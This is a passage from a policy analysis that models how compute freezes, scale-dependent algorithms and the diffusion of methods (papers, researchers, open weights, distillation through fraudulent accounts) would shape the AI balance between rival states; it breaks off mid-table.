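Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. With A for algorithmic efficiency and X for experiment compute, their equation can be written as

rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−h) × X^λ

where λ is the return to extra experiment compute and h describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If X keeps growing at a steady pace, A settles into steady growth at λ/h times that pace. Whitfill and colleagues combined this with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

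Under OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, the rule implies that systems able to do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Adding the growth of human staff to the model changed little, since halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. The model assumes no acceleration from AI systems that do research, and its main test used only two families of models.

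A freeze goes further than this slowdown by holding X constant, so the growth rate of A gradually falls towards zero. The table below applies the equation to a freeze that begins while A is growing threefold a year, with h set to 1 for illustration. In the last column, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. That column uses Ho and Whitfill's figure for the growth of OpenAI's compute, about 3.7-fold a year.

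| Years after the freeze | Efficiency if g stays at 3 | Efficiency with experiment compute frozen | The same, with cheaper experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 | 12.8 |

Over the first three years, g averages about 1.6 and 1.9 in the two freeze columns. Growing staff would keep it from falling to 1. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, g would settle at about 1.3 if staff grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate they use for OpenAI, and nearer 1.2 if staff grew 1.6-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

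A g between about 1.3 and 3 is therefore defensible for the first few years of a stock freeze, and 2 is a reasonable single guess. The top of the range fits Barnett's finding that many innovations need little compute, and the bottom fits the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues. Ho's best guess of 10 would hold only if he is right about the present rate and a freeze barely affects it. That could happen if most progress comes from better data, but there is little evidence to support relying on it. A per-run ceiling would restrict experiments less, so g would probably be in the upper part of the range. Catching up with existing models would still be faster than any of these rates.

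The value of a lead depends on g as well as on its length. A state whose methods are L years ahead of its rival's gets g^L times as much effective compute from each chip. At g = 10, a six-month lead multiplies effective compute by 3.2. The factor is 1.7 at g = 3, 1.4 at g = 2, and 1.14 at g = 1.3. A gain of 14% could easily be smaller than the error in counting the other side's chips.

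## Proportional and absolute gaps when efficiency multiplies unequal stocks

If both sides learn every new method on the same day, a freeze on unequal stocks keeps the ratio of their effective compute constant, but the absolute difference grows every year.

In this example, the two sides have stocks of 9 and 1, and A triples each year for both. The example assumes that a new algorithm gives a small run the same proportional gain as a large one, which isn't always true.

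| Years after signing | Larger side's effective compute | Smaller side's effective compute | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 72 |
| 3 | 243 | 27 | 9 | 216 |

The absolute gap is A × (9 − 1), so it triples every year, while the proportional gap never moves.

Diffusion therefore restores the frozen ratio but does not make the two sides equal. The smaller side still gets much better AI, and after two years it has as much effective compute as its rival had when the cap was signed.

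### How long the smaller side waits

The two-year wait follows from a general formula. Suppose a capability takes a fixed amount of effective compute, and the smaller side reaches it D years after the larger side. In that time, methods improve by a factor of g^D, which has to make up for a shortfall in chips of r. So

g^D = r, which gives D = ln r / ln g

At a ratio of 9 to 1, D is 2 years if g is 3 and about 11 months if g is 10. The table below applies the formula to Parrack's ratios of 3.5 for laboratories and 9 for countries, and to the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16.

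| Compute ratio r | g = 1.3 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 9 | 8.4 years | 3.2 years | 2 years | 11 months |
| 16 | 10.6 years | 4 years | 2.5 years | 14 months |

This wait is separate from the diffusion lag L, because it occurs even though the smaller side has every method from the first day. If methods also took time to reach the smaller side, the total delay would be D + L.

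If a freeze slows algorithmic progress, it delays when anyone reaches a dangerous capability, but it also lengthens the period in which only the larger side has it. If g is 2, a reasonable guess for the first years of a stock freeze, that period is a little over three years at a compute ratio of 9 to 1. If g keeps falling, it is longer. On the forecast in which frozen experiment compute is the only input to research, the smaller side would need about seven years to match the capability its rival had on signing day. If better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs, it would need just under four.

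The smaller side could shorten the wait by concentrating its chips, because the relevant r is the ratio between training runs. If it put 45% of its chips into one run and the larger side put in 10% of its own, the larger side's run would be only twice as large, and at g = 3 the wait would be under eight months. The smaller side would then have fewer chips left for experiments and for running its finished models.

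### Why a lag measured today would lengthen

The average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models comes from years in which Chinese developers were adding chips as well as improving their methods, and both helped them to catch up. If the smaller side's compute grows by a factor of c each year, the wait is

D = ln r / ln(g × c)

A freeze sets c to 1, so the same r takes longer to overcome.

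*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses growth factors of 5 a year for the training compute of the largest models and 2.8 a year for algorithms. Together, these raise effective compute 14-fold a year. At these rates, a side with one-ninth of its rival's compute would be about 10 months behind while compute was growing, and just over two years behind under a freeze.

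When effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the observed seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.7-fold gap in effective compute. With chips frozen and g still at 2.8, the smaller side would take about 18 months to close that gap. If the freeze also slowed g to 2, closing it would take about 27 months.

These figures are rough. Chinese training compute may have grown more slowly than fivefold a year, and if it grew threefold, the seven-month lag would become 14 or 15 months rather than 18. Distillation from American models has probably also shortened the observed lag. With MIRI's overall guess of 20-fold a year for catch-up, seven months would become about 11. The lag gets longer in every version because the freeze always removes something that was helping the smaller side catch up.

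### Access, performance and ceilings

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the effect of better efficiency into an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before. Both effects happen at once, and because of the performance effect, the leader also improves while others catch up.

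Their example has three developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model is good enough, which nobody can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the medium one, and finally an individual with very little money. By then the large investor has moved on to things the others cannot do. If two states have compute stocks of 9 and 1, and a capability takes 27 units of effective compute, the larger state reaches it after one year at g = 3 and the smaller state after three years.

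Pilz and colleagues first assumed that budgets stay constant and that everybody shares the efficiency gains. They then relaxed both assumptions, because real investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and leading companies publish less than they used to. Under a stock freeze, budgets would be nearly constant, so their simplest model fits a capped world better than the uncapped one they were writing about.

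They also describe ceilings, where a better model stops being more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. When the leader is near a ceiling, the performance effect barely helps it, while the access effect still helps everyone else, so the smaller side catches up.

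A frozen ratio can therefore look like a growing gap or a shrinking one, depending on the measure. The table below shows the same 9 to 1 ratio, with g = 3, on four measures. It assumes that on signing day the smaller side's best model succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time and gets 10% of the questions on a fixed test wrong.

| Measure | Signing day, larger and smaller side | Two years later | Absolute gap |
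|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 9 and 1 | 81 and 9 | grows ninefold |
| Length of task completed half the time | 27 and 10 hours | 74 and 27 hours | grows 2.7-fold |
| Capability on Ho and Denain's scale | 0.37 units apart | 0.37 units apart | stays the same |
| Errors on a fixed test | 7.1% and 10% | 5.1% and 7.1% | shrinks from 2.9 to 2.1 points |

The task-length row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that the time horizon rises as effective compute to the power 0.45. Their fit levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling off is real, the larger side's horizon will be less than 2.7 times the smaller side's at higher levels of compute. The capability row uses Ho and Denain's k of 0.168. The error row assumes that errors fall as compute to the power 0.155, the exponent Gundlach and colleagues use for a model's loss.

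In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" one whose budget stays flat, while both benefit from the same algorithms and cheaper hardware. They found that if a metric has an upper limit, the gap between the developers' scores eventually closes, even though the gap in their compute grows without end. If the metric has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the metric rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few metrics rise that slowly.

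Frozen stocks disadvantage the smaller side less, because the ratio stays at r. The gap should then close on any smooth measure that rises more slowly than the logarithm of compute, and it stays constant on a measure that rises exactly with the logarithm.

The absolute gap in errors can take a long time to shrink. With an exponent of 0.155, halving the error rate takes nearly 90 times as much compute, or about four years of progress at g = 3. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its starting size would take more than 13 years. The proportional gap would not shrink, and the smaller side would make 1.4 times as many mistakes as the larger however few either made. That ratio matters to an operator who lets an AI system run for thousands of steps unsupervised.

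### Which gap matters for which fear

If a state fears that its rival will get a dangerous capability first, the natural measure is the delay in years, because that is how long one side has the capability alone. Fogelson and colleagues point out that for some dangers, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Past that threshold, the size of the gap matters much less. They argue that on such measures, limits on a rival's compute delay the rival but don't permanently stop it.

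Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could also use this delay to prepare defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for something a weaker model had helped to design.

The value of a two-year delay to the leading state is harder to estimate. RAND sets out two views about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. On one view, rivals invest and imitate, and the early advantage wears away as it did with earlier technologies. On the other, the leader could use the delay to entrench itself so firmly that its rival never catches up. If the second view is right, comparing effective compute five years after signing is pointless, because the contest would already be over.

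The delay can also mislead when the capability needs little compute. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Both sides could train a model of that size on signing day, so the 9 to 1 ratio would give the larger side no head start.

#### Counting copies

Another fear is having fewer AI workers than a rival. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow, and RAND suggests thinking of the copies as employees. It compares chips to production lines, since a factory with few lines can still make an excellent product but cannot make it in large numbers. China might match the best American model and still have a tenth as many AI workers.

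Parrack argues that this is America's real advantage. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. He treats nine as roughly a minimum. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China and the American laboratories together each spent half a unit on research, China would have 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American laboratories each spent half a unit instead, the ratio would be 15.

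The proportional gap seems the right measure when copies compete against copies. If there are nine defenders per attacker, there are still nine per attacker after both sides triple their numbers. A freeze with shared algorithms also seems to keep this balance stable, even if one side dislikes it.

The absolute gap matters when AI adds to something that isn't growing. Suppose two countries have 100 million workers each and can run 90,000 and 10,000 AI workers on signing day, each as productive as a person. At first, AI adds less than 0.1% to either workforce. After six years at g = 3, the countries have about 66 million and 7 million AI workers, so the first country's total workforce is 1.5 times the second's, even though the ratio between their AI workforces is still 9 to 1. The ratio between the total workforces would keep moving towards 9 to 1 as AI did more of the work. At g = 2, the same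 six years would give the first country only a 5% advantage.

The growing absolute gap is the best argument that algorithmic progress can upset a balance without any algorithmic lead. It applies only when a freeze leaves the countries with unequal stocks, and it assumes that extra AI workers remain useful, which they may not. Suppose the job is to guard 100,000 critical computer systems, with one AI copy for each. On signing day, the larger country can cover 90% of them and the smaller one 10%. Two years later, each country can run nine times as many copies, so the larger can cover every system and the smaller can cover 90%. The difference in the number of copies has grown ninefold, but the difference in coverage has fallen from 80 percentage points to 10.

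Copies also interfere with one another's work. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research only about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held at 9 to 1, it would do research about three times as fast. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, separates the number of "digital workers" available for tasks AI can already do from the share of tasks AI can do at all. Having nine times as many copies adds workers but does not increase the share of tasks AI can do.

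#### Direct contests

In some contests, all that matters is being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. Military uses of AI might be similar, in which case a small edge in quality could matter a lot, even on a task where both sides' models were near the performance ceiling.

Board games offer a clean way to measure how compute affects such contests. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and played them against one another. A model trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the result would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Under that rule,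 a player with 9 times its opponent's compute would win 90% of games.

The 90% wouldn't change if shared algorithms tripled both players' effective compute. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that multiplying every player's underlying strength by the same number adds the same amount to every rating, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

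Performance also has a ceiling here, since no player can do better than perfect play. Once both sides reach it, extra compute gives neither an advantage. In Jones's experiments, the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, so in a complicated contest the ceiling may be too far off to matter.

War may not work like Hex, however. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two ways in which resources might determine the chance of winning. In the ratio form,

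p₁ = E₁^m / (E₁^m + E₂^m)

and in the difference form,

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E₁ − E₂)))

where p₁ is the larger side's chance of winning, and m and k set how much an advantage counts. Hirshleifer wrote about resources in general, and here E stands for effective compute. With m = 1, stocks of 9 and 1 give the larger side a 90% chance, and shared algorithmic progress never changes it. With k = 0.1, the larger side starts with a 69% chance. After one year at g = 3 it has 92%, and after two years it has more than 99.9%, even though neither side has gained any lead in algorithms. A smaller state that believed in the difference form would have every reason to break out of a freeze early.

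Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes under idealised conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield and full information. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser can retreat to a refuge, information is poor and the winner gets tired. Most real wars look more like the second kind, which supports the alarming result. But that result also depends on k staying fixed while both sides' forces become many times more effective. If the same advantage in units counted for less as the totals grew, the larger side's chance of winning would rise more slowly or not at all.

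The view that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute offers a way to choose between the two forms. Replacing E with ln E turns the difference formula into the ratio formula, an equivalence that Jia and Skaperdas (2011) note in *Technologies of Conflict*. So if the chance of winning depends on the difference in capability, and capability is logarithmic in effective compute, a frozen ratio of effective compute gives constant odds.

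There is some evidence for a logarithmic relationship between compute and capability. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a straight line between the logarithm of training compute and an Elo rating for single-player tasks. The rating compares two models' scores as though the models had played each other. Ho and Denain's capability scale has the same form, but only because they assume it.

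A constant gap of 0.37 points on the capability scale is also a constant ratio of 2.7 in the length of task a model can do, so the gap in hours grows as models improve. We can't tell from the scale alone which of these matters militarily.

Evidence from actual fighting is thin. Jia and Skaperdas found only a few attempts to estimate these formulas from battles. The main dataset covers battles from 1600 to 1989, most of which lasted a day or less. Hwang reports no consensus on which of the two forms is more plausible. For AI, the ratio form is only a default, but it is the more reasonable one because it matches the results from games and doesn't depend on the units used to count compute.

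Equal ceilings on training runs set r to 1, but they would not give the two sides AI of equal strength in direct contests if a treaty ignored the chips used after training. A model can use extra compute while it is playing to search further ahead before each move. In Jones's experiments with Hex, using 15 times as much compute during play made up for cutting training compute to about a tenth. At that rate, a state with nine times as many chips could use them all during play and gain as much as it would from a training run roughly 6.5 times larger. The advantage would probably be smaller outside Hex, since Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns when models use more compute to attempt longer tasks.

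## When better algorithms favour the side with more compute

If compute is frozen at a ratio of 9 to 1, the ratio of effective compute stays at 9 to 1 only if each new algorithm gives small training runs the same proportional gain as large ones. Such an algorithm is scale-independent. For example, if it halves the compute a developer needs at 10^15 FLOP, it also halves it at 10^25. A scale-dependent algorithm gives large runs a greater proportional gain. When both sides adopt one, the side with the larger runs gains more, so the ratio of effective compute widens even though neither side has added chips.

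### Three innovations at different scales

Layer normalization is a fairly clear example of a gain that doesn't need scale. It rescales the signals inside a network separately for each input, which steadies training. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, an LSTM with layer normalization needed about 60% of the usual training steps. Developers still use it, or a close variant, in large models.

The Transformer is the clearest case of an algorithm that favours the side with more compute. It compares every word in a text with the others all at once, so it can use thousands of chips, but the comparisons take a lot of compute and a small model gains little from them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency, based on the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The base Transformer beat or matched the best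 earlier English-to-French system with about 1/23 of the training compute. A bigger Transformer matched a group of older networks working together, using about 1/52 of their training compute.

Multi-query attention is harder to classify. A Transformer makes comparisons through many parallel "heads" and stores data for each one while generating text. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set of data. When Noam Shazeer proposed it in 2019, it saved almost nothing in training and made the model very slightly worse, but it cut the time to produce each piece of text from 46 microseconds to 3.8. That saving matters more as models grow and texts get longer, so Sanderson and colleagues count multi-query attention as scale-dependent.

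They also tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain for each. A gain of 2 means the method reached the same loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needed more.

| Method | Model with about 50 million parameters | Model with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (a way of marking word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
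| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word attends to only some others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention methods hurt the small model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as the theory predicts. Neither produced a training gain at either size, so the belief that they help at scale comes from other people's work. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by nearly half as the model grew. If that pattern continued, these methods would help the smaller side more. It may not, because the two models differ in size by only a factor of about two, and Sanderson and colleagues trained each for 50,000 steps when a full run takes about 600,000.

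### Rebuilding a decade of progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues covered a wider range of compute. They began with ablations, replacing one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older version and measuring how much worse the model got. The newer position of the normalization step helped most, making training 87% more efficient. The newer word-order encoding made it 44% more efficient, and the newer activation function 17%.

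Four changes separate a modern Transformer from a 2017-style one, and multiplying their separate effects gives an expected 3.55-fold gain in efficiency. When the researchers reversed all four at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. The parts of each design work well together, so replacing one alone does more damage than replacing the set. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each word, multiply that gain by a little under ten. The total is about 76-fold, far short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

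The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = B × C^(−α)

C is training compute, B is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable. A larger α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The measured α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

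The difference between 0.067 and 0.093 compounds as compute grows. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale the researchers assign to 2023, the gain from switching to Transformers is 352-fold and the gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing is 3.7-fold. Together these make up the 88% of progress that the researchers trace to scale. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from the same decade of ideas, less than the 32-fold that hardware would have provided over ten years at the pace of Moore's law.

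### From 9 to 1 to 22 to 1

Suppose an algorithm's gain grows as C^k, where C is the size of the training run. (This k has nothing to do with the constants called k in the earlier formulas for capability and conflict.) Effective compute is then

E = C × aC^k = aC^(1+k)

and the constant a cancels when one side's effective compute is divided by the other's:

E₁/E₂ = (C₁/C₂)^(1+k) = r^(1+k)

If k is 0, the ratio stays at r, which is the equal-multiplier case. Ho reports for Epoch AI, from an earlier version of the paper, that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Thirty times the compute raised the gain 4.1-fold, so k is about 0.42. The slopes in the latest version give 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The two translation results that Sanderson and colleagues used also imply about 0.4, but they compare the Transformer with different models, so the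 agreement may be luck.

With k at 0.4, a compute ratio of 9 to 1 becomes an effective compute ratio of 9^1.4, or about 22 to 1. If the new algorithm multiplied the larger side's effective compute by 9, it would multiply the smaller side's by only 3.7, leaving the smaller side with less than half the effective compute its rival had before the discovery.

The table shows the result for other ratios and values of k.

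| Ratio between training runs | k = −0.2 | k = 0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 9 | 10 | 22 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 16 | 18 | 49 |

The column for 0.05 is about what the changes between the 2017 and the modern Transformer would produce, since 0.093/0.089 − 1 is 0.045. Ordinary refinements of an existing design would barely change a 9 to 1 balance. A negative k means a method helps small runs more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a possible example, a paper claiming that filtering out poor training data helps at low compute but eventually hurts as compute grows.

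The figure of 22 measures the larger side's advantage in units of LSTM compute. After the switch, that side still has nine times as much Transformer compute as the smaller side, but extra compute now makes more difference. On the fitted curves, a side with a ninth of its rival's compute had 16% more avoidable loss when both used LSTMs, and has 23% more when both use Transformers. With LSTMs, a side would have fallen that far behind only if its rival had 22 times as much compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and Denain assume, the gap between the two sides grows by 40% when they adopt Transformers and then stops growing.

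### Why 22 to 1 is an illustration

Both sides already have the Transformer, so its effect is part of the balance a treaty would freeze on signing day. The ratio would widen only if somebody found another scale-dependent design after the treaty took effect, and that design could have any value of k.

The measured k is also uncertain. The final experiments were small, taking three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Ho points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate by five orders of magnitude, and today's largest runs are four orders beyond that. The fits are tight, but small errors in the slopes change the results greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by a quarter either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.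 An error of that size in the LSTM's slope would turn 9 to 1 into between 16 and 29 to 1. The LSTM could well scale better than measured, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs.

In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader objected that experiments this small could miss improvements whose benefits only appear later. A co-author told another critic that the study covers innovations only up to mid-2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train models to reason. These omissions could hide further gains that depend on scale. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning do, because a small model rarely succeeds often enough to have anything to reinforce, but it knows of no clean measurement. The study credits mixture-of-experts designs with the same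 twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two papers that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, both still rising with compute. Because Chinese and American developers already use such designs, much of this effect also predates any treaty.

Better data, the main rival explanation for the measured gains, might also favour large runs, but nobody has shown that it does. The history is therefore a poor guide to the size of scale-dependent gains and a somewhat better guide to how often they occur. Gundlach and colleagues found two large, scale-dependent changes in eleven years, with small refinements in between. One or two more might occur during a decade-long treaty, or none might, since a freeze would prevent the growth in training runs that made the earlier ones worth adopting.

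### Run size under the two caps

A per-run ceiling largely removes the effect from training. When both sides train at 10^24 FLOP, r is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. Both could easily reach that ceiling, since a thousand H100s would take about 12 days. The ceiling also rules out gains that only appear in larger runs. Forethought argues that the MIRI draft's ceiling would hold up better than the draft's threefold figure for algorithmic progress suggests, because much of that progress came from applying the same few ideas to ever larger runs. The draft's proposed ban on algorithmic research would then be less necessary.

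Besides running more copies of its models, the larger side could use spare chips to produce synthetic training data, unless the treaty counted that compute as part of the training run. Innovations like multi-query attention would speed up both sides' copies by about the same factor if their models were similar in size.

A stock freeze doesn't remove this effect, because each side can still choose the size of its runs. If both put the same share of their chips into their largest run, the ratio between those runs is 9 to 1, and a new design with a k of 0.4 raises it to 22 to 1. The smaller side could reduce its disadvantage by concentrating its chips in its largest run. If that brought the ratio down to 2 to 1, the new design would raise it only to 2.6 to 1.

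Scale-dependent designs give both sides more reason to concentrate their compute in fewer training runs. Combining ten runs into one gives ten times the effective compute if k is 0, and 25 times if k is 0.4. Under a stock freeze, each government would have reason to merge its laboratories' training efforts, but the side with fewer chips would have to give up more of its experiments and working AI systems to do so.

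With fewer experiments, the smaller side would also be more likely to overlook designs that pay off only at large scale. A laboratory that tried sparse attention only on the smaller of the two GPT-2 models would have found that it needed nearly twice the compute, and would probably have dropped it. Josephson argues that well-equipped laboratories have an advantage because they can experiment at scales where such effects appear. When compute is growing, a good design eventually becomes hard to miss. Forethought suggests that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold at today's scale. With compute frozen, neither side would discover a design that pays off only above the largest run either could do. If a design starts to pay off at a scale between the two sides' largest runs, only the larger side could see the benefit, and the smaller side would gain nothing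 by copying it.

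## How algorithmic ideas pass between rival AI powers

When a new method works at the scale on which both sides train, the ratio set by the cap returns once the side without the method learns to use it. How long this takes depends on how methods pass between rivals. Sometimes the rival gets only the idea. In other cases it also gets the unwritten know-how behind the idea, the training data, or the whole model. Different people can stop each of these transfers.

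### Papers and open-weight models

Researchers everywhere can read a published paper on the same day, at almost no cost. Noam Shazeer published multi-query attention in 2019 while working at Google. Five years later, DeepSeek published a method that addresses the same memory problem by compressing the data each attention head stores. It also published GRPO, which lets reinforcement learning use fewer computing resources by removing the second model that judges the first. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had adopted a later DeepSeek method, which cuts the computation Transformers need for long texts.

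American companies with far more compute than DeepSeek also copy it. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models in 2025 with DeepSeek's GRPO method, partly on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in its own systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose so little about their training that outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed, but Epoch AI observes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature.

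A rival that obtains an open-weight model can run, modify and query it without limit. The release usually leaves out the training data, so the rival may gain a capability without learning how to build the next one. Chan notes that many Chinese firms publish detailed technical reports alongside their weights, which supply some of the missing information.

Finished models now travel mostly from China to the United States. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, and MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) lists Perplexity, Cursor, DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey as other American users of Chinese models. It also cites an estimate that Chinese open models handle more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. Chinese models' share of the wider market is smaller,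 because most people who use Anthropic's Claude models don't go through OpenRouter.

A laboratory can stop publishing its papers and model weights, and its government can order it to, but neither can take back copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

### Copying what a rival has shown to be possible

Competitors can learn from a product launch that an approach works, even if the developer keeps the method secret. They can then put compute into that approach with much less risk of waste. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it could be done.

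OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and the model did better with more time to think, but it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November and released R1, with its weights and an account of its training, in January 2025. Several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute than OpenAI.

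However, DeepSeek may have trained R1 on data taken from its rivals, as well as reimplementing their idea. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had been extracting reasoning from American models since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek told the journal Nature's referees in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model contained answers written by AI.

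AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example. DeepMind demonstrated it at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020 and described its design only in outline. Working from that outline, researchers at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, a program of nearly the same quality, by July 2021. DeepMind published its full method that same month, so the researchers saved little time by not waiting, but they would have had a working program even if DeepMind had never published. They also needed far less compute than a frontier language model requires, so the seven months are a poor guide to how quickly a rival could copy such a model.

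A developer can close this channel only by keeping the result itself secret. American laboratories already do this for a time. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

### Researchers who change employers

Papers leave out much of what their writers know, including which variants failed and which warning signs to ignore during a long training run. Researchers who change jobs take this knowledge with them. Their new employer can use it immediately, but it goes out of date as the old employer's methods change.

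Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI later that year. Higher American pay draws researchers the other way. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so American laboratories benefit from their Chinese education and early research experience. The smaller number who return give Chinese laboratories more direct knowledge of frontier work.

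Some know-how travels without anybody changing jobs, because researchers at competing laboratories in San Francisco go to the same parties.

Employers have limited power to stop employees from moving to rivals. California's courts won't enforce a contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor, while Chinese law allows such contracts for up to two years. Governments can do more, since they issue visas and can stop their own citizens from travelling.

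### Distillation through paid access

When a developer sells access to a model, competitors can collect its answers through an ordinary paid account and use them to distill the model. American companies don't offer their best models in China, so Chinese laboratories go through resellers, which open thousands of accounts under false identities, often using stolen cards or credentials.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as the model is released, but still has to train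 on them.

In June, Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory since April. By September, Anthropic was reporting a much larger number. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and daily averages calculated from them.

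| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
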